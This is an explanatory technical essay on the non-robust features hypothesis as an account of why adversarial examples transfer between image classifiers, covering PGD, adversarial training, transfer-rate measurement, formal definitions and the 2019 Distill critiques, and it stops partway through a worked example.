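# The non-robust features hypothesis as an explanation of adversarial transfer

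## Adversarial examples and transfer between models

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, even though the model classified the original correctly. The change is too faint for a person to notice. The altered input often fools other classifiers too, including ones that other people trained separately and that were not used to compute the change. Researchers call this transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes the non-robust features hypothesis as an explanation.

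### Classifiers and perturbation budgets

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has ten classes, including airplanes, cats, ships and trucks. Each of its images is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. A loss function turns the scores and a label into a single number, which is small when that label has a high score and large when it has a low one. An attacker can use the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

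An adversarial perturbation must be limited in size, because otherwise anyone could make a classifier output "dog" by replacing a cat picture with a dog picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in ordinary 8-bit colour. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to change every value by about 0.009 (a little over two steps out of 255), or to change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone. Changing every value of such an image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, so budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly.

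*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why such small changes can matter, using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n weights with average absolute value m, moving every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. No single value changes by more than ε, but the shift in the total grows with n, which is large for images.

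### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way of finding a damaging perturbation within the budget. The untargeted form, in which any wrong answer will do, runs as follows under an L-infinity budget:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label y at the current point.
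3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss.
4. Set any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep every value a legal pixel value.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat a fixed number of times. In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 4:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

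Under an L2 budget, step 3 uses the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and step 4 shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

The other form aims at an intended class, the class the attacker wants the model to output (most papers write "target class"). Here the attacker replaces the correct label y with the intended class c and reverses the sign of the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, c))\right)$$

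The loss for c now falls, and if the attack works, c ends up with the highest score. Ilyas and colleagues used the L2 version of this attack in the experiments behind their hypothesis, taking 100 steps of length 0.1 within a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

PGD is a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, an attack introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues that takes a single step of size ε and so needs less computation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. In support, it reported that PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at very similar losses, even though the end points lay far apart.

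### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average loss on unperturbed images and their labels. This loss does not include the points near each image, so the resulting model is accurate but not resistant to small perturbations. The standard CIFAR-10 model of Ilyas and colleagues classified 95.25% of test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 4.49% under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25, and to 0% with a budget of 0.5.

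Adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed copy that raises the current model's loss as far as the attack can manage, and trains the model to give that copy the original label. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over the parameters θ of an average worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right)$$

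PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training steps carry out the outer minimization. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean images and one-step attacks, which cut one network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that this faster method gives no protection against PGD at large budgets, so they trained on PGD examples instead. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With an L2 budget of 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues reached 90.83% on clean images and 70.90% under attack. Researchers call such models robust, always with respect to a particular budget. In both cases, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by several points.

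The second dataset in the work on non-robust features is Restricted ImageNet. ImageNet is a large photograph collection, commonly used with 1,000 classes, and in 2019 training robust models on all of it was difficult and took a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used only part of it, merged into nine broad classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Of the 203 original classes included, 118 are kinds of dog, so a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58% on a test set with equally many images from each original class. Accuracies on this dataset therefore look better than they would on a balanced one. The L2 budget was 3, compared with 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but the images are larger. Spread evenly over an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 3 changes each color value by about two steps out of 255, close to the CIFAR-10 figure.

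### Measuring transfer

A transfer experiment uses two models, a surrogate and a target. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate, whose parameters, and therefore gradients, are available, then gives the same perturbed image to the target without adjusting it. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that succeed on the target. Papers differ in what they count as a success and which examples they include in the denominator.

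In a hypothetical example, an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, each towards an intended class, and the surrogate model outputs that class for 990 of them. The target model misclassifies 520 images, all among those 990. Of the 520, it had already misclassified 50 before the perturbation, and it outputs the intended class for only 30.

| What counts as success | Divided by | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
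| Any error by the target model (520) | All 1,000 images | 52.0% |
| Any error by the target model (520) | The 990 that fool the surrogate | 52.5% |
| An error the perturbation caused (470) | The 950 the target model first got right | 49.5% |
| The intended class (30) | All 1,000 images | 3.0% |

Papers differ in which examples they count when calculating a transfer rate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review with its own benchmark, divides by all adversarial examples. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) counts only examples that fool the surrogate, and *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target model classified correctly before the attack.

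The first two rows of the table nearly agree because the attack almost always fooled the surrogate. They would differ more with a weaker attack. If only 500 of the 1,000 images fooled the surrogate and 260 of those also fooled the target model, the transfer rate would be 26% of all images but 52% of the successful ones, and the second figure would make the weak attack look as good as the strong one.

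Errors on clean images can also badly distort measured transfer rates. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 model with perturbations computed on a standard-trained copy, and its accuracy was 86.0%. Counting every error as a transfer gives a rate of 14.0%, but the model already misclassified 12.7% of the clean images, so the perturbations raised its error by only 1.3 percentage points.

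In practice, the biggest gap is between causing any error and causing the intended one. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran PGD towards randomly chosen classes on ImageNet models. Between 20% and 23% of the perturbed images fooled a target model of a different architecture, but only 0.3% to 0.6% were classified as the intended class, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) had found much the same. Even when the intended class only had to be among a second model's five highest-scoring classes, the highest match rate was 10%. When Inkawhich and colleagues instead perturbed images to imitate the intended class at a layer inside the surrogate model, the target model classified 15.9% to 30.9% of images as that class, so the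 low figures for PGD are due at least as much to the attack as to the models.

Success on the surrogate does not guarantee transfer. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, an iterated sign attack (PGD without the random start) at an L-infinity budget of 16/255 fooled its surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50, on 99.6% of 1,000 images. The same adversarial images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but transferred better, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% and the transformer on 11.9%. Some of the gain from the extra steps is therefore specific to the surrogate.

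### The puzzle

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report transfer in deep networks. They had found that tiny perturbations could make a network misclassify almost any image, and they expected these perturbations to depend on the training run and differ between networks. They trained six models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, computed adversarial examples for each, and tested them on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Some of the models were linear classifiers and others were networks with two hidden layers, so transfer did not require a shared architecture.

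They then split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled a network from one half fooled networks from the other on 5.1% to 8.2% of test images, while random noise of the same size caused errors on 2% to 3%, about the rate for clean images. This effect was weak, but when they scaled the perturbations up from an average change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the transfer rate rose to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of that size still had almost no effect.

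In the same experiment, at the larger perturbation size, examples computed on one network fooled a second network with different layer widths, trained on the same half of the data, 98% of the time. They fooled a network with identical layer widths, trained on the other half, 43% of the time. Changing the training images reduced transfer far more than changing the architecture, but many examples still transferred in both cases, and an explanation has to cover both facts. The networks were small and the dataset easy, but a year later Goodfellow and colleagues described the same pattern as common across a wide variety of models.

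Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both are vulnerable to direct attack. Transfer, where it occurs, therefore needs an explanation beyond the vulnerability of each model.

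Transfer is also uneven. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested whether surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights produced transferable examples from the same images. Among images whose adversarial examples fooled a target model at least once, the surrogates agreed on 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for attacks aimed at a chosen class. Transfer rates are regular over many images, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular adversarial example will transfer.

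Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations can work by altering non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label across the dataset but that a change within the perturbation budget can reverse. Models trained separately on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them for the surrogate model will often reverse them for the target model too.

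## What counts as a non-robust feature

### The 2019 definitions

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function f that takes an input x and returns a real number. The average brightness of an image is a feature, and so is a score for how furry the animal in it looks. Their definitions cover two classes, with a label y that is either +1 or −1, and average over the distribution D that generates the pairs (x, y). To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data:

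$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = 1$$

Without this step, multiplying a feature by 100 would make it look 100 times as predictive.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

A feature's usefulness is the largest ρ for which this holds. When the two classes are equally common, usefulness is the correlation coefficient between the feature and the label, so it cannot exceed 1. If a feature f correlates negatively with the label, then −f is useful.

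A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. The left-hand side is the feature's robust usefulness. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero on clean data but does not satisfy this inequality for any γ of zero or more. Its robust usefulness is therefore negative, so an attacker can make the feature point, on average, to the wrong class. Strictly, the definition depends only on the sign of robust usefulness, so a feature whose usefulness drops from 0.9 to 0.05 under attack is still robust.

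A classifier, in this framework, is a weighted sum of features followed by a decision:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

A deep network fits this form if the features are the activations of its last layer before the output. Standard training minimizes a loss that falls as the weighted sum agrees better with the label, and a feature affects this loss only through its usefulness. Standard training therefore doesn't favor a robust feature over an equally predictive fragile one, but adversarial training does.

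With more than two classes, a perturbation can change which class a feature correlates with. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) therefore defines features for each class separately, and a feature for class c is non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with some other class j instead.

### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a distribution that makes these quantities easy to calculate. In the version used here, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of 401 numbers. One number, the strong coordinate, equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. Given y, the other 400 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.1y and variance 1.

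Each of the 400 weak coordinates barely predicts the label. Its usefulness is about 0.1, and its sign matches y only 54% of the time. Their average predicts the label much better because averaging reduces the noise. The average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√400 = 0.05. Dividing it by its standard deviation over both classes together, √(0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.1118, gives a feature with variance one and usefulness 0.1/0.1118 = 0.894. The sign of this feature is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it matches y 97.7% of the time.

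An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can change every number by up to 0.2. Subtracting 0.2y from each weak coordinate moves its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, a change of only a fifth of that coordinate's noise. The average is then distributed as if the input came from the other class, so its usefulness is −0.894 and its accuracy is 2.3%. The strong coordinate moves from y to 0.8y when it was right and from −y to −1.2y when it was wrong. Its robust usefulness is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.6, and its accuracy stays at 90% because its sign never changes. The average is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, and the strong coordinate is a robust one.

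The result is reversed for the same data under the L2 norm. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.2 can flip the sign of the strong coordinate every time by changing only that coordinate, but spreading the same budget evenly over 400 coordinates moves their average by only 1.2/20 = 0.06.

| Feature | Clean data | L-infinity budget 0.2 | L2 budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 400 weak coordinates | usefulness 0.894, accuracy 97.7% | −0.894, 2.3% | 0.358, 78.8% |
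| Strong coordinate | usefulness 0.8, accuracy 90% | 0.6, 90% | −0.4, 0% |

It makes no sense, then, to call a pattern non-robust without naming a norm and a budget.

A feature's usefulness can also disagree with its accuracy. With an L-infinity budget of 0.9, the strong coordinate has a robust usefulness of −0.1, so the definition classes it as non-robust, yet its sign still gives the right label 90% of the time. Its robust usefulness is negative because the perturbation enlarges the rare errors and shrinks the frequent correct values. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) avoids this problem by evaluating a feature on its performance as a classifier.

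The most accurate classifier on clean data uses all 401 numbers, weighting each by its evidence, and is right 98.8% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong coordinate is right with probability p, a classifier that errs on a share e of clean inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most e·p/(1−p) once the L-infinity budget is twice the mean of the weak coordinates. Here that limit is 9 × 1.2%, or about 11%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate gets 90% with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is nearly nine points lower than the best possible.

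This trade-off is a property of this distribution, and useful non-robust features do not always cause one. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional dataset where one boundary separates the classes perfectly even under attack. Standard training learns a different boundary, which is equally accurate on unperturbed data but fragile under attack because it also uses a predictive feature that the attacker can reverse.

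### Vulnerability as a mismatch of two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a model in which they could express vulnerability as a formula. A fair coin again decides the label, and the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud, centred on μ* for one class and on −μ* for the other:

$$y \sim \{-1,+1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_*, \Sigma_*)$$

The covariance matrix Σ* describes how widely the clouds spread in each direction. The learner estimates a mean μ and a covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable, and then classifies x by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. The inverse covariance gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little, which is sensible because a small displacement in such a direction is strong evidence about the class.

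The estimated covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a displacement v the length $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$. This measures v in units of the data's spread. The attacker's budget is in the L2 norm, which treats all directions alike. A short L2 step along a direction in which the data varies little is therefore long in the Mahalanobis distance that the classifier uses.

Theorem 1 puts a number on this. The attacker raises the loss, which is the negative log-probability that the learned Gaussian assigns to the input, but pays a penalty for the size of the perturbation, with a constant C setting the price. (The theorem states the penalty in terms of the L2 length, while the solution in the proof is the one for squared length.) Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the average loss by

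$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d$$

where d is the number of dimensions. If σ₁ to σ_d are the variances along the axes of the cloud, this is the same as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

A wide direction adds almost nothing to the sum, while a narrow one's contribution grows without limit as its variance falls towards 1/C. With C = 5 and two directions that each have variance 1, the total is 1.1. With variances of 1.7 and 0.3, which have the same sum, the total is 8.3. By the second part of the theorem, the increase for a fixed total variance is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions. The data's distance and the attacker's distance then differ only by a constant factor.

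Ilyas and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that this mismatch corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features. The formula contains Σ* but not μ*, so a narrow direction raises the loss even if both classes have the same mean along it. Such a direction carries no information about the label, so it is not a useful feature. A narrow direction yields a useful, non-robust feature when the class mean along it is large compared with the spread but smaller than the attacker's budget. The theorem also concerns the loss of a fitted Gaussian, which doesn't directly measure how many inputs are misclassified under attack.

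Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training learns in the same setting. The learned mean is still the true one, μ*. For small enough budgets ε, the learned covariance is

$$\Sigma_r = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \frac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \frac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where λ falls as ε grows. With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns Σ* itself. As the budget increases, the identity matrix I gets more weight and the learned cloud becomes rounder. Take the variances 1.7 and 0.3 again, with 1/λ = 0.2. The learned variances are 2.08 and 0.64, so if the class means are equally far apart in both directions, the classifier's weight on the narrow direction falls from 5.7 times to 3.3 times its weight on the wide one. The model still uses the fragile direction but treats it as noisier than it is. For the proof, Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker's squared length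 equal ε² on average over the data, where the original problem fixes it for every input. The two versions converge as the number of dimensions grows, so the two-dimensional figures here only illustrate the formula.

The 400 weak coordinates in the earlier example all have variance 1, and equal variances are the least favorable case for an L2 attacker. This is why their average survived the L2 attack in the table but failed under the L-infinity attack, which lets the attacker move every coordinate at once.

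### Goh's linear features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the hypothesis, together with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give an overview of the exchange. One of the commenters, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such features look like in the simplest case, where f is a weighted sum of the input values with weight vector a, divided by its standard deviation $\|a\|_\Sigma$. Robust usefulness then splits into two terms:

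$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most that the attacker can subtract. The dual norm $\|a\|_*$ depends on the budget's norm. It is the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 budget and the sum of their absolute values for an L-infinity budget. In the worked example, the weights of the average sum to 1 and the second term is 0.2/0.1118. This is exactly twice the usefulness, so the result is −0.894, as before.

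Goh looked for non-robust features in the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features, a standard set of directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Under an L2 budget, a direction's robustness is proportional to that variation. The fine-grained, high-frequency directions were both less robust and less useful. Goh found no single direction that was useful and fragile, but he could build such features in two ways.

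One example is an ensemble, which Goh built by taking all the directions below a certain level of robustness, giving each a sign according to its correlation with the label, and adding them up. The sum is useful even though each direction alone barely is, as with the average of 400 weak coordinates. Goh considered this the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other is the contaminated feature, a mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. Suppose the inputs of the worked example had one more coordinate z, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, that is unrelated to the label. Mix the strong coordinate with a little of z:

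$$f = 0.995\,x_{\text{strong}} + 0.1\,\frac{z}{0.01}$$

This function has variance one and a usefulness of 0.796, just below the 0.8 of the strong coordinate alone. But an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can move z by 20 standard deviations, so the robust usefulness of f is 0.796 − 0.199 − 2.0, or about −1.4. By the 2019 definition, f is a useful, non-robust feature. All of its predictive power comes from the strong coordinate, but the attack works mostly by changing z, which is unrelated to the label.

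If all the fragile features of real networks were contaminated, attacks would exploit the networks' reliance on irrelevant patterns, which is a flaw in the models. The hypothesis instead attributes attacks to predictive patterns in the data. The formal definition cannot distinguish these two situations, and Goh concluded that no succinct definition yet did.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that their definition allows contaminated features but replied that their experiments rule them out. They had trained new models on the shifted-label set, in which each image is perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled as that class. If the fragile features were all like f, the attack would change z and leave the strong coordinate pointing to the original class. A model trained on these images would learn to associate the strong coordinate with the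 wrong label and to rely on z, which is pure noise on clean images, so it would do badly on the original test set. The trained models did far better than chance on that test set, so the perturbations must have carried something that is predictive by itself.

The argument shows that some of the fragile features of the tested networks are predictive in their own right, but it does not rule out that others are contaminated, since a network could rely on both kinds. It also makes the hypothesis depend on the experiment rather than the definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their experimental findings as a stronger statement than the definitions can express.

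### Whether the definition is vacuous

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made a more basic objection and declined to use the definition because "we believe it is vacuous". First, he argued, every distribution has non-robust features under the definition, so saying that a dataset has them tells us nothing about that dataset. Second, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, so which features exist depends on which functions one considers.

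Such a counterpart is easy to construct in the worked example. The strong coordinate takes only the values +1 and −1. Let g return the coordinate's value when it is exactly +1 or −1, and the opposite of its sign otherwise. On real data g equals the strong coordinate, so its usefulness is also 0.8. But g flips if the attacker changes the coordinate by one thousandth, and its robust usefulness is −1 for any budget above zero. The same construction works for continuous data, using a function that reverses only on a set of probability zero with points close to every input.

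The definition of Ilyas and colleagues admits every function from inputs to real numbers, including g, which nobody expects a neural network to learn. Excluding g requires restricting the functions, for example to linear ones, as Goh did, or to those that a certain kind of network learns in training. The claim that a dataset contains useful, non-robust features then becomes substantive, but it is about both the dataset and a family of models. Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition, which would depend only on the geometry of the data, but said he knew of no satisfactory one.

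The reply to Nakkiran does not address this objection. It discusses his experimental results on attacks that do not transfer and restates that useful non-robust features exist. The shifted-label experiment does count against g as a description of real networks, for the same reason that it counts against contamination, since a model trained on perturbations that flip g would learn the wrong classes. The experiment therefore answers the worry that the hypothesis might be empty in practice. But the definition is still broader than what the experiment found, which was fragile patterns that certain networks learn from certain image collections and that predict labels on new images. Elsewhere in their responses, Engstrom and colleagues grant much of Nakkiran's second point, writing that a dataset can contain well-generalizing fragile features that only some architectures can learn.

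Later work has mostly used a restricted definition of a feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats each unit of a network's last hidden layer as a feature and states that a feature is a property of a classifier. The 2026 paper on biomedical images refers to features that a given model has learned. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* derives its features from a network's tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. This gives a definite list of functions with measurable usefulness and robustness. All three definitions avoid vacuity, but they make the features depend on the model. This matters for transfer because the hypothesis requires separately trained models to learn the same features, and the presence of those features in the data does not guarantee that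 they will.

### Fragile, invisible and high-frequency

The formulas that define non-robust features do not refer to human vision, but accounts of the hypothesis often describe these features as patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) divides each image into robust features that humans perceive and non-robust ones that they do not, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) also presents the hypothesis in terms of imperceptible patterns. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* is more careful and calls unrecognizability a side effect of fragility.

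Whether a feature is robust has only a limited connection to whether people can see it. Researchers usually choose a budget small enough that people do not notice the change or alter their judgment of the image. If such a change reverses a feature, people were not relying on that feature, but they may still be able to see it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) mentions a variant of MNIST in which the location of a single pixel encodes the digit. Anyone can see a bright pixel on a black background. But moving it to the place that stands for another digit means darkening one pixel and lighting another, a change with an L2 norm of at most √2 (about 1.4), so an L2 budget of 1.5 makes the feature non-robust. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.3 it is robust, because the bright pixel can fall only to 0.7 and the others can rise only to 0.3. Conversely,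 a pattern too faint for people to notice is robust to any budget well below its own strength.

People also commonly use "high-frequency" as shorthand for "non-robust". The spatial frequency of a pattern is how rapidly its brightness alternates across the image. Broad patches of colour are low-frequency, while fine texture and sharp edges are high-frequency. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images from which they had filtered out most frequencies. When only high frequencies were left, the models were more than 50% accurate, even though a person could see almost nothing in the images. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer discussed such findings in the Distill exchange, and argued that non-robust features are one case of models' more general tendency to rely on superficial correlations in their training data. In reply, Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result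 as another example of models learning from patterns that look meaningless to people.

The filtering experiments show that both high-frequency and low-frequency patterns can be useful. Models that saw only low frequencies, in images that looked like blobs of colour, still exceeded 30% accuracy. But filtering does not measure robustness. To test robustness, Yin and colleagues added noise of a single frequency at a time and found that a standard CIFAR-10 model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. However, their noise had an L2 norm of 4, eight times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues set for adversarial perturbations on the same dataset, so the result provides little evidence about which features a small, carefully chosen perturbation can reverse.

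Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by restricting attacks to chosen frequencies. High-frequency attacks were the most effective against standard models trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from it, models were sensitive mainly to low- and middle-frequency perturbations. The low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible on these larger images, so a perturbation can be invisible without being high-frequency. Models trained on the larger images also depended more on low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

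Other studies also found that the frequencies at which models are vulnerable depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found Tiny ImageNet models much more vulnerable at low frequencies and CIFAR-10 models vulnerable at both ends, and attributed the pattern to both the model's frequency bias and the data. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that a standard model trained on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, is sensitive to low-frequency but not high-frequency noise. The belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, which Maiya and colleagues call a misconception, came largely from experiments on CIFAR-10.

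## The argument from shared features to shared vulnerability

Ilyas and colleagues get from non-robust features to transfer in two short paragraphs. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. The data contain useful non-robust features.
2. Standard training leads a model to use any useful feature, fragile or not.
3. Models trained independently on data from the same source learn similar non-robust features.
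4. Standard attacks such as PGD move these features and do not only exploit quirks of the surrogate.

If all four hold, a perturbation computed on the surrogate also moves features that the target model relies on, so the target model is likely to misclassify the image too.

### What would show each premise false

Any function counts as a feature under the 2019 definition, so the first premise can be refuted only if it is limited to features that networks can learn from a training set. It would then be false if every pattern that a small perturbation can reverse were useless for classifying new, unperturbed images. In the example with 401 numbers, this would happen if the 400 weak coordinates had mean zero for both classes, so that only the strong coordinate predicted the label. An attacker could still fool a model that had accidentally given weight to the weak coordinates, but the attack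 would not reverse anything predictive. The main evidence against this possibility is the shifted-label experiment.

The claim that standard training uses whatever is useful rests on a simplified loss, the negative of the average agreement between the label and the weighted sum of features. When the two classes are equally common, this loss equals

$$-\sum_f w_f\,\rho(f)$$

where ρ(f) is the usefulness of feature f. For a weight vector of fixed length, the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to usefulness. The average of the 400 weak coordinates, with a usefulness of 0.894, would therefore get more weight than the strong coordinate, with 0.8. The losses used for real networks are less simple. Once a model classifies the training images well from some features, another feature carrying the same information lowers the loss only slightly, and the model may never learn it. The premise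 would be false if networks that could learn both kinds of feature reached their accuracy through robust ones alone. Standard training would then produce models that resist attack, and on CIFAR-10 it does not. But a network can also be fragile for reasons that have nothing to do with useful features.

The argument seems weakest where it moves from one model to two. Ilyas and colleagues reason that non-robust features belong to the data distribution, so classifiers trained on independent samples from it "are likely to utilize similar non-robust features". This is plausible but does not follow, because data can contain more useful features than any one model needs. Any 200 of the 400 weak coordinates are enough for a classifier with 92.1% accuracy. Two models could therefore use different halves and be equally accurate without sharing a vulnerability.

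Tramèr and colleagues raised the same possibility as a thought experiment, and their MNIST variant is a concrete case of it. On the ordinary images, a linear and a quadratic model both distinguish 3s from 7s with more than 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples transfer between them at a rate above 60%. They then altered two central pixels so that the pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels now predicts the label perfectly. The quadratic model can compute this product and relies on it, while the linear model cannot. An attack on the quadratic model changes the signs of these pixels, which does not fool the linear model, and the linear model's adversarial examples don't fool the quadratic one. An attacker must combine the two perturbations to fool both. Both models use patterns that are predictive and easy to reverse, but they use different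 ones. This dataset is artificial, and how much models can differ in this way on ordinary photographs is an empirical question.

Engstrom and colleagues describe two possible worlds in which attacks succeed. In World 1, a model gives a large weight to a pattern that doesn't help classify natural images, and an attacker can get either class by shifting that pattern slightly. In World 2, the attacker reverses patterns that do help. The shifted-label experiment can distinguish the two, because a model that learned from World 1 perturbations would do badly on clean images.

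The two worlds can coexist in a single perturbation. Nakkiran's example is a dog picture perturbed towards "airplane". The gradient is likely to make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against blue sky, but it also has a random-looking component that is peculiar to the model. PGD follows both. Nakkiran found a way to follow mainly the peculiar component, and the resulting adversarial examples rarely transfer. The premise can therefore hold for standard attacks without holding for adversarial examples in general.

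### Two models that share some of their features

The 400 weak coordinates can also show how much transfer to expect when two models share only some features. Suppose each model averages 200 of these coordinates and classifies by the sign of the average, and the models share k of them. Each average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√200 = 0.071, so each model classifies 92.1% of clean inputs correctly, whatever k is.

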